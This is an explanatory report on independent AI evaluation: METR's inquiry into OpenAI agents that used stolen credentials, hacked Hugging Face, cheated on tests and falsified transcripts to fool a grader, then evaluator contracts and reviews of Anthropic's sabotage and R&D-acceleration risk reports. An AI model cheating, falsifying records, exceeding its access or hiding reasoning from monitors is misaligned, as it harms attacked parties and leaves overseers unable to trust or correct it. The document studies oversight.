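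The investigators used Sol to read the transcripts because they could not have read them all themselves. Most transcripts were many millions of tokens (word pieces) long. Even at 2 million tokens each, 1,300 of them would take one person about 65 working years to read. But Sol made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second review by an AI agent suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

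The investigators found no case of Sol lying to them, but they say they might not have noticed if it had. A model from another developer might have had different blind spots, but using one would have required OpenAI to expose raw reasoning text to a competitor's system, unless METR had run a model with public weights on OpenAI's computers.

OpenAI also chose the dates the audit covered. A letter to the company from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), citing *The New York Times*, said the audit had covered data from only one week. Officially the period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but METR saw just one transcript from before 7 July. OpenAI said it chose 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. These dates make sense for a study of that attack, but they left out two related problems that OpenAI had described. Agents had been using unauthorised message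 boards since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

### METR's July list

According to The Decoder, METR proposed in July that companies systematically log agents' misbehaviour and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst cases. In a report that May, METR had counted 44 incidents across four developers. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but said a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner.

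The table compares the July list with the August investigation. For each question, the middle column lists the kinds of access METR requested that would help most in answering it.

| Question | Useful access | In August |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and under what conditions? | Transcripts, interviews with staff | Answered, though OpenAI redacted some context about the main model's training and use |
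| What safeguards were active? | Interviews, transcripts | Partly answered: Sol's cybersecurity filters were off. The agreement excluded how well safeguards worked |
| How did the agents' reasoning change? | Complete transcripts | Mostly answered for 7 to 13 July |
| Did they deceive people or work together? | Complete transcripts | Collaboration established; subtle deception not ruled out |
| Would they have done worse in other circumstances? | Running every model involved | Excluded, and the main model was unavailable |
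| Did particular training runs cause the behaviour? | Searching the training data; retraining without parts of it | Excluded |
| Would the company's remedies address the causes? | Access to the models and training data | Excluded |

METR got the staff interviews it had asked for and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. By the third visit, it also had nearly all the relevant transcripts. It did not get the main model or any training data. Other developers can therefore learn a good deal from the August report about what a group of agents may do, but much less about how to train agents not to do it.

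### What OpenAI could remove

METR could describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. Wijk and colleagues state at the top of the report that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

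The investigators also disclose that they knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. They say this pressure, which no redaction would reveal, affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. Adan and colleagues had described this kind of pressure on testers in general terms, but these investigators acknowledge it in their own report.

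### The Anthropic inquiry

Anthropic later agreed to let METR investigate the break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests. If METR can rerun the models involved, it could examine causes that it was unable to examine at OpenAI. On 23 November, METR's list of updates included reviews of Anthropic's risk reports but no report on the break-ins. The list also omitted the August report on OpenAI, so METR may have published one that the list leaves out. In August, METR announced funding commitments of about $71 million, partly to investigate AI incidents.

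### Facts or clearance

People can mistake a narrow investigation of an incident for approval of everything the company did. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent another incident. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the two organisations published their reports on the same day. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, but a reader could easily assume that METR had endorsed it.

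Representative Greg Casar sent OpenAI questions about several cybersecurity incidents and asked for its logs. In its answer of 31 August, OpenAI cited METR's assessment and its own publications. METR had read some of the logs privately, but OpenAI had still not released them, and a follow-up letter from Casar's office called the answer "insufficient" for that reason.

Officials seem not to have taken the report as clearing OpenAI. Blumenthal used METR's findings in his letter to press the company harder. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the outside inquiry as incomplete and limited in scope. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reported that 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve evidence, and that researchers had since said its agents used at least ten more undisclosed sites.

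Hawley then chaired a Senate hearing on 30 September. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Hawley said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified and gave senators the August report's figures on the message board and the attack. He called the hacking of Hugging Face "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal", meaning the agents' effort to cheat on their tests.

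Painter also said that the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating. The August report adds that the agents tried to falsify transcripts to deceive a grader they imagined, not human overseers. According to Liu, Painter said OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, while METR's report says at least tens of thousands.

In written testimony, Chris Painter told senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems had done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). He called for more public disclosure of incidents and of the abilities of leading models (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). At the hearing, Senator Andy Kim raised the concern that companies may never report many incidents.

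In this case the limited investigation was better than none. It showed that the apparent motive was wrong, uncovered falsified records and gave Congress a source of facts other than OpenAI. OpenAI's own report might have included some of those facts anyway, but the public would have had to take the company's word for them.

The verdict would be less clear if METR had found little. Agents compromised more of OpenAI's systems in the week after 13 July, so a reassuring report on the week before would have been accurate for that week but badly misleading about the whole episode. The risk of such a misleading report is greatest when the company under investigation chooses the dates.

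Common Dreams reported that two experts, Arnold and Llerena, want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. They said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. Such a body could have demanded the records from May and from after 13 July without that consent.

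## Who decides what is published: the contracts for evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR could publish its findings on the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had agreed in advance to allow this, subject to redactions. That agreement covered one incident and a few days of work. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated longer agreements with evaluators who would work inside the companies, and both companies wanted a say in what those evaluators told the public.

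### METR's early contracts

METR did its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude under NDA, without the access it thought a proper evaluation needed. Outsiders still came to believe that it officially oversaw every leading developer and would speak up if anything alarming happened. METR wrote *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* to correct this belief because it feared making the companies look safer than its work could show them to be.

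METR's staff thought that the companies' reluctance to give access limited outside testing more than METR's own capacity did. They already had the idea of placing a METR employee inside a company to observe how it worked, which would take fewer resources than a full evaluation. An Anthropic employee doubted that any outside body could yet audit the company properly. A critic replied that Anthropic could at least promise METR early access and let it publish its findings.

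By 2025 METR was publishing reports on OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out in May 2026, dropped that step. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and none of them had a right to approve it. METR assessed how each company used AI internally over a fixed month instead of testing a model before its launch, so no release date cut the work short. The exercise had four steps:

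1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made minor edits in response to their comments, but it had sent the draft as a notice, not a request for approval.

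Until a company approved a disclosure in step 3, it could leave the exercise for any reason without the public being told. METR wrote the private reports before that point, so a company could have read its report, disliked it and withdrawn. All four named companies stayed, but readers of the public report could not tell whether another had joined and left.

The companies could also redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves. METR noted a redaction only when it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says that several interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

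METR also says that its need for good relations with the companies affected the report. It objected to few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful researcher might have cut those claims anyway. The missing comparisons are a bigger loss, because readers will want to know whether one of the four companies is more dangerous than the rest.

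METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Letting companies leave silently was a reasonable concession to persuade four competitors to try something unprecedented. It would be harder to defend in the second round, which METR tentatively planned for late 2026, because the companies would know what kind of report to expect.

### What vetoes, redactions and delays do to a report

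Suppose that Tern, the invented laboratory, has evaluators inside Corvid. They draft two sentences: "We judge the risk that Corvid's agents could evade its monitoring to be moderate. In June, agents deleted their own logs in 12 of 400 sampled tasks, and the monitor caught 5 of the 12." What the public reads depends on Corvid's rights:

| Corvid's right, if it uses it | What the public reads |
|---|---|
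| Veto | Nothing |
| Redaction that Tern may not mention | The first sentence |
| Redaction that Tern may mention | The first sentence, and a note that Corvid removed evidence important to it |
| Delay of 60 days | Both sentences, two months later |

If Tern isn't allowed to mention the redaction, readers can't tell this report from one based only on Tern's general impression. If Tern is allowed to mention it, readers still don't learn about the deleted logs, but a journalist or legislator knows to ask Corvid what was redacted.

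The power to delay publication would be the mildest of these powers in a slower field. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart in September 2026. At that pace, a report held back for 60 days could describe a model the company had already replaced.

A redaction right also covers more of an evaluator's evidence as the evaluator gains access. Someone working inside the company gets almost all their evidence from internal documents, unreleased models and conversations with staff, so a right to remove "non-public information" applies to nearly all of it. More access can therefore make an evaluator's conclusions better supported while leaving less freedom to publish the supporting evidence.

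### Promises in September

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on leading AI companies to slow down. In a passage on evaluators, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Amodei wanted each company to give an outside team ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished products and how the company trained its models. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for the other companies.

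Amodei also said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Neither phrase rules out redaction, because a company could leave an evaluator's conclusions alone and still insist that the supporting evidence is confidential. Amodei's statement also covered only "key" findings, so someone would have to decide which findings qualify.

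Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture on 18 September. It said embedded evaluators would be able to observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees. It also said that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. The announcement gave the expected investment but did not specify who would approve Accenture's reports.

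### The negotiations behind them

On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks in reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies sought strict control until at least 5 October, weeks after their public promises.

The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors, so the parties discussed having company employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. A third person, familiar with earlier dealings with the companies, told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect is often the information an evaluator needs to judge risk. That overlap led to arguments and redactions.

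The sources were anonymous, and a company's opening position in a negotiation is often tougher than the contract it signs. The report shows that "editorial independence" had no agreed meaning when OpenAI offered it, but it doesn't show that either company broke its promise.

The companies have good reason to fear leaks. An embedded evaluator might learn which training method produced a jump in ability, and could pass it on without copying any files. Reuters also noted that both companies were seeking valuations in the trillions of dollars as they prepared for possible stock market listings, so a leak would do them more harm.

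Observers would reduce that risk, but they would also make evaluators less useful. An engineer who doubts a safety test may not say so with a manager's representative in the room, and frank conversations with staff were one of the benefits Anthropic had advertised. The company would also learn which records interested the evaluators before they finished their work.

A ban on working at two laboratories could apply to individuals or to whole organisations. If it applied to individuals, it would fit METR's existing rule that only the researchers working on an unreleased model know which company made it. But a small organisation would need a large share of its staff to comply. METR's staff page lists 25 technical staff, excluding leadership, and embedding six at each of the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report would occupy 24 of them.

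A ban on organisations working with both companies would do more damage, because an evaluator who has seen only one company's safeguards cannot tell whether they are unusually weak. Anthropic and OpenAI did not impose such a ban, since METR had agreements with both by mid-November.

### The resulting terms

On 15 October, two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it would let evaluators read the confidential material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. It also said it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

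The six members of METR's team can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk-assessment team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*).

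Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, got less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. In September, Anthropic had described embedded evaluators in general as having access comparable to an employee's, but its October terms offered this in full only to METR. Anthropic was also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July.

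In mid-November OpenAI named four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Two of them, METR and Apollo Research, had tested its models before. The other two are Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems, and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

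| | METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's other evaluators | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Less than METR's | An agreed scope for each |
| Veto | None | Not reported; narrower rights to publish than METR's | None reported; assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Yes | Not reported | Yes, for confidential information |
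| Delay | None reported | Not reported | OpenAI can request one |
| Right to say that text was removed | Yes, and whether findings depended on it | Not reported | METR normally seeks this right; not reported for the others |
| Who pays | Donors fund METR, which accepts free model use | Anthropic pays Accenture | OpenAI generally offers to pay outside assessors; METR accepts no payment |
| Who can end it | Anthropic, according to Gyges | Not reported | Not reported; no law obliges OpenAI to keep these four |

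The loss of the veto is an improvement. Under the OpenAI contract excerpts from 2025, OpenAI could stop a report from being published by doing nothing. METR can now publish its main conclusion about Anthropic even if Anthropic objects.

Anthropic's right of redaction is broad as written, although Anthropic presented it as narrow. In its assessment of 5 November, METR wrote that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" in the text. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence as confidential information that could speed up other developers.

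METR had set out its approach to transparency on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. Under this approach, METR states at the top of a report whether the developer used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Similarly, a financial auditor signs a clean opinion if the accounts are in order and a qualified one if something important is wrong or missing. The Frontier Risk Report carried the equivalent of a clean opinion, and the November assessment of Anthropic carried the equivalent of a heavily qualified one.

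Such a statement has limits. METR says some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they protected. A statement also does not answer Cotra's objection that other researchers need to see the evidence, and Anthropic's terms let the company decide whether they do.

Anthropic kept Amodei's promise on conclusions. Whether it gave up "editorial control" over key findings depends on whether a finding includes the facts behind it. OpenAI's terms are harder to judge because assessors may be free to refuse a request for delay, or their continued access may depend on agreeing to it.

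### Evaluators and bank examiners

Anthropic has twice compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners. Amodei's essay cited government supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees, and the October announcement compared METR's team to resident examiners. American regulators station examiners at the largest banks.

Those examiners get their powers from statute, so a bank cannot dismiss them for asking unwelcome questions. An examiner of a national bank can inspect all of its affairs and question its officers under oath. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination risks up to five years in prison. If examiners find an unsafe practice, their agency can order the bank to stop it, fine the bank, or remove the officers responsible.

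METR's team has none of these powers. It cannot compel employees to answer, punish false replies, or stop a training run it thinks is dangerous. It could warn Anthropic about such a run and, subject to redactions, the public.

METR, however, has more freedom to publish than a bank examiner. American regulators keep their reports and ratings of individual banks secret and forbid the banks to disclose them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, according to Michael Barr's review for the Federal Reserve. Depositors had no right to see any of them. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, can publish an examination report if a bank has not acted on its recommendations within 120 days, but must first give 90 days' notice.

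This secrecy is easier to accept in banking because the agency that reads the report can act on it, although it acted too slowly with Silicon Valley Bank. METR can only inform people, and every redaction reduces what it can tell them.

Bank supervisors also see everything unredacted, since a bank cannot withhold a document from its supervisor to keep it from competitors. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR has a similar right to see unredacted material. On 4 December White (2026) refused a request from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee for the unredacted November report. White accepted that redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason to keep material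 from competitors does not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in private.

Byrne's distinction is sound, and bank supervision depends on it. Anthropic could fairly answer that a parliamentary committee lacks a bank regulator's staff and secure systems. That would be a reason to let members read the report in a locked room on Anthropic's computers, without giving them a copy.

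### Whether METR can act as a check

Evelyn Aswad, a law professor, asked on the legal site Just Security whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight (Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*). Gyges had already argued that it would not on 16 September, a month before Anthropic published METR's terms. Gyges objected that METR is not independent enough and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR holds.

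The objection about authority is still the strongest. The October terms gave METR a right to publish, but Anthropic granted that right and could decline to renew it. If Anthropic expelled the team, METR could presumably tell the public, and the risk of embarrassment would deter the company to some extent. That deterrent is weaker against a gradual loss of access, because a company could answer questions more slowly or invite evaluators to fewer meetings without doing anything newsworthy.

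METR's six-person team is small, given that it is supposed to follow Anthropic's models, training methods and security. The team doesn't have to cover everything, because SecureBio and Accenture are also evaluating Anthropic. But those evaluators have less access and narrower publication rights, so they can't fully make up for the team's size.

The objection about METR's independence concerns personal ties more than money. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would generally have a conflict of interest. By that standard, METR might have to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

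METR publishes a conflict of interest policy and says it will disclose in its reports any conflict it cannot remove. Disclosure lets readers discount a report, but they can't know by how much. A strict accounting rule, however, would shrink a field that is already small.

Bank supervision suggests that legal powers alone would not solve this problem. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. In 2009 Beim reported that supervisors, who had statutory powers and government salaries, had been too deferential to the banks. Evaluators who share an office with Anthropic's staff and depend on their goodwill face at least as much pressure to defer.

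Gyges goes too far in calling the plan so suspicious that it looks like an attempt to evade and sabotage oversight. A company trying to escape scrutiny would be unlikely to give evaluators the right to tell readers that it had removed their best evidence. The more modest charge, that Amodei's comparison with banking overstates what METR can deliver, is correct.

Anthropic says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models and that embedded evaluators do not reduce its accountability. This addresses the fear that the company will blame METR after an accident, but not Gyges's complaint that nobody outside the company can make it meet that responsibility.

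According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as much as access. Embedded work may be especially hard to repeat because it relies on internal records and conversations that other teams won't have.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR and Accenture have very different sources of funding. METR takes no money from AI companies. It relies on donations from foundations, individuals and pooled funds, with some support from the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office.

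Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it wants evaluators that do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole easily meets the financial requirement. Even $1 billion from Anthropic over five years would average $200 million a year, about 0.3 percent of the roughly $70 billion in revenue that Accenture reported for its 2025 financial year. Faculty, the much smaller business that leads the work, could depend on the contract far more heavily.

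The operational part is more awkward because Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as Stanciuc reported. It also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. An Accenture team that found a serious flaw in Claude would be criticising a product that its own colleagues use every day and may recommend to clients. Anthropic sees an advantage in these ties, because Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice. That knowledge is useful for work on business uses and safeguards, but judgements about catastrophic risk would be better left to evaluators without such ties.

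Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, has taken money from OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, which joined a $50 million funding round for Goodfire in 2025. The investment gives Goodfire no obvious reason to be lenient with OpenAI, but it gives OpenAI a reason to be careful about what Goodfire sees.

Anthropic says it is paying evaluators directly because the pooled or government funding it would prefer does not exist yet. The company deserves credit for admitting this. Its preference can be tested by whether it helps to create a pool, or contributes once somebody else creates one.

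The source of the money is only part of the problem. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency gets most of its budget from fees on the banks it supervises, but few people would call its examiners the banks' employees, because the fees are compulsory and the banks don't choose their examiners. Accenture's arrangement has neither protection, since Anthropic selected the evaluator and decides whether to keep paying.

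A company can give up some of that control without waiting for a law. In 2019, Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its decisions about what users may post. Meta could not take the money back if it disliked a ruling, though it could decline to add more. Anthropic could put five years of evaluation money into a similar trust and let the trustees choose the evaluators. This would not give evaluators any more right to publish, but they would no longer have to worry that Anthropic would stop hiring them after a harsh report.

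## Redacted evidence and a disputed number: METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's right to tell readers about redactions mattered most in its work on Anthropic's risk reports. A risk report is a developer's published argument about how dangerous its models are. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's reports between October 2025 and November 2026. At first Anthropic redacted little, and METR agreed with its reasons. By the end, METR was investigating whether AI had sped up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence.

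### How a review works

For a full review, Anthropic gives METR the unredacted report and shows it which passages it plans to remove from the public version. METR sends written questions, interviews staff and comments on the redactions. Anthropic can revise the report in response, and METR then publishes its verdict. Some reviews are much more limited. For the review published on 20 October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, because Anthropic had engaged them before it announced closer access for METR.

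When METR reviews a risk report, it looks for weaknesses in the developer's argument on a question the developer chose. It can produce different kinds of finding in its own assessments, where it chooses the question and builds the case itself. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 relied partly on the systems that monitor its models, and METR published a review of that report on 12 March 2026. Two weeks later, METR published the results of a separate test. One of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities that even a careful reader of an argument about monitoring would be unlikely to find.

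### October 2025: small redactions and a useful question

Anthropic's first risk report assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or deliberately doing poor safety research. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, arguing that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

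METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk was low. METR objects mainly to Anthropic's argument that a model would need an elaborate plan to conceal its motives in its written reasoning, and that Opus 4 could not carry out such a plan. METR answers that the model might have learned in training not to write such motives down, which takes no plan. It adds that the model might also recognise a test without reasoning about it, which would make Anthropic's behavioural tests less reassuring than they looked.

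METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist like the one it had used for GPT-5. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide suspicious reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The mistake was apparently honest, and it would probably have stayed in the report if METR had just read the text without asking for details.

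METR also wanted to know whether Anthropic's answers matched what its employees believed. It got permission to interview staff who had not seen the answers, and Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak evidence about a whole company.

Anthropic asked METR to judge what the redactions covered, whether the stated reasons for them were sound, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR called the redactions relatively small but did not count them. The redactions removed details of how Anthropic filters training data, trains its models and changes them between generations, and of the state of its internal research. METR accepted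 both of Anthropic's reasons, the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. It thought publishing the details would have done little for transparency or safety, or even done some harm.

Two of the redactions did affect METR's assessment. One concealed an estimate of how much more "effective compute" Anthropic had used for Opus 4 than for an earlier model. Effective compute is the computing power a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without improving its algorithms. The other redaction concealed the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the contents, but recommended that it summarise them. Anthropic then added a statement to the public report that it had shared this information with METR. METR could not directly verify the estimate.

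An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. The total fell because Anthropic had dealt with many of the issues in the draft. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication and changed nothing in it.

### March and May 2026: sound conclusions, weaker arguments

Anthropic gave METR a version of its Opus 4.6 sabotage report dated 11 February 2026, and then a revised version on 3 March. METR reviewed both, explained the differences in an appendix, and advised readers to use its review of the February version because that review covered the report as METR had first received it. This is good practice because, although a developer deserves credit for fixing its mistakes before publication, readers also need to know how good its reasoning was before an outsider corrected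 it.

METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe resulting from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It was less satisfied with the tests of the model's behaviour, which could miss problems if the model recognised that it was being tested. The tests had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew of, and METR (2026) took this as a sign that there might be more. The private version of the report that METR received apparently contained five passages that Anthropic had left out of the public one. METR gave no overall verdict on those redactions in its summary. It expected Anthropic to publish changes much like those in the March version.

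METR's May 2026 review was the harshest. It covered a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about automated research and development (R&D), in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. It added that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which can matter in a small survey.

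METR also objected to the argument itself, which concentrated on whether a model could fully automate research. METR argued that AI could greatly speed up research before then, and that this could also be dangerous. Within six months this was the main question between METR and Anthropic.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because, since the model's release, METR's own tests had suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. In March, METR had also said it would be less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence about the model, but Anthropic did not have it when it decided to release Opus 4.6.

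METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that in May Anthropic had made no specific redactions for METR to comment on, although non-public evidence was important to the review. A developer can avoid redactions by never writing the sensitive evidence into its report, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. METR also reviewed an updated version, as it had in March, and expected Anthropic to correct the survey count.

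### The August 2026 report: below two, or about two

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Mythos 5, another model called only "Model 2", and several others. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. METR had raised this possibility in October 2025 and March 2026.

The section on automated R&D caused more trouble. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code going into Anthropic's products. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added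 that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

The factor of two comes from Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The version that took effect in July 2026 sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
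2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

METR calls this an early-warning threshold. Crossing it means that AI has begun to shorten the time in which a company, its evaluators and governments could notice a danger and respond, not that a model is about to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had rewritten the threshold since its previous risk report, and said in August that its models had not reached it.

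METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. An acceleration factor is a ratio:

acceleration = current rate of progress / earlier rate of progress

Suppose that Corvid, the invented developer, measures its models on an index that used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19.7. Its acceleration factor is 19.7 / 10, or 1.97. If the earlier rate was really 9.8 points a year, the factor is 2.01. A 2 percent error in the baseline can therefore change whether Corvid has passed two, and few measurements of AI progress are that precise.

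METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "not yet by a factor of 2", which is true of 1.97 but would be equally true of 1.2. A reader who imagines 1.2 will think the threshold is some way off and that Anthropic could easily tell if it were crossed. With "roughly two", the reader would understand that the company is at the threshold and can't be sure which side it is on.

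Anthropic had a case for saying the factor was below two, since this directly answered whether it had reached the policy's threshold of two, and the company believed its estimate erred on the high side. It also acknowledged uncertainty. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic said publicly that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, and The Next Web reported that the company's clearest tests no longer registered improvements. But none of this would lead a reader to guess that the central estimate was almost exactly at the threshold. Withholding the admission that Anthropic might already have passed two is also much harder to justify than withholding the data behind it, since a competitor could not learn how to train anything from the admission.

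METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold by then. Their disagreement was therefore about how to describe a close result.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published that review alongside an assessment of its own. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also shared its own analyses of the speed-up and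 forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the true factor was nearer 1.3 or 3.

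The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one. It dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which let it include models the company never released.

| How METR measured it | Acceleration |
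|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or assumptions such as how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa notes that METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

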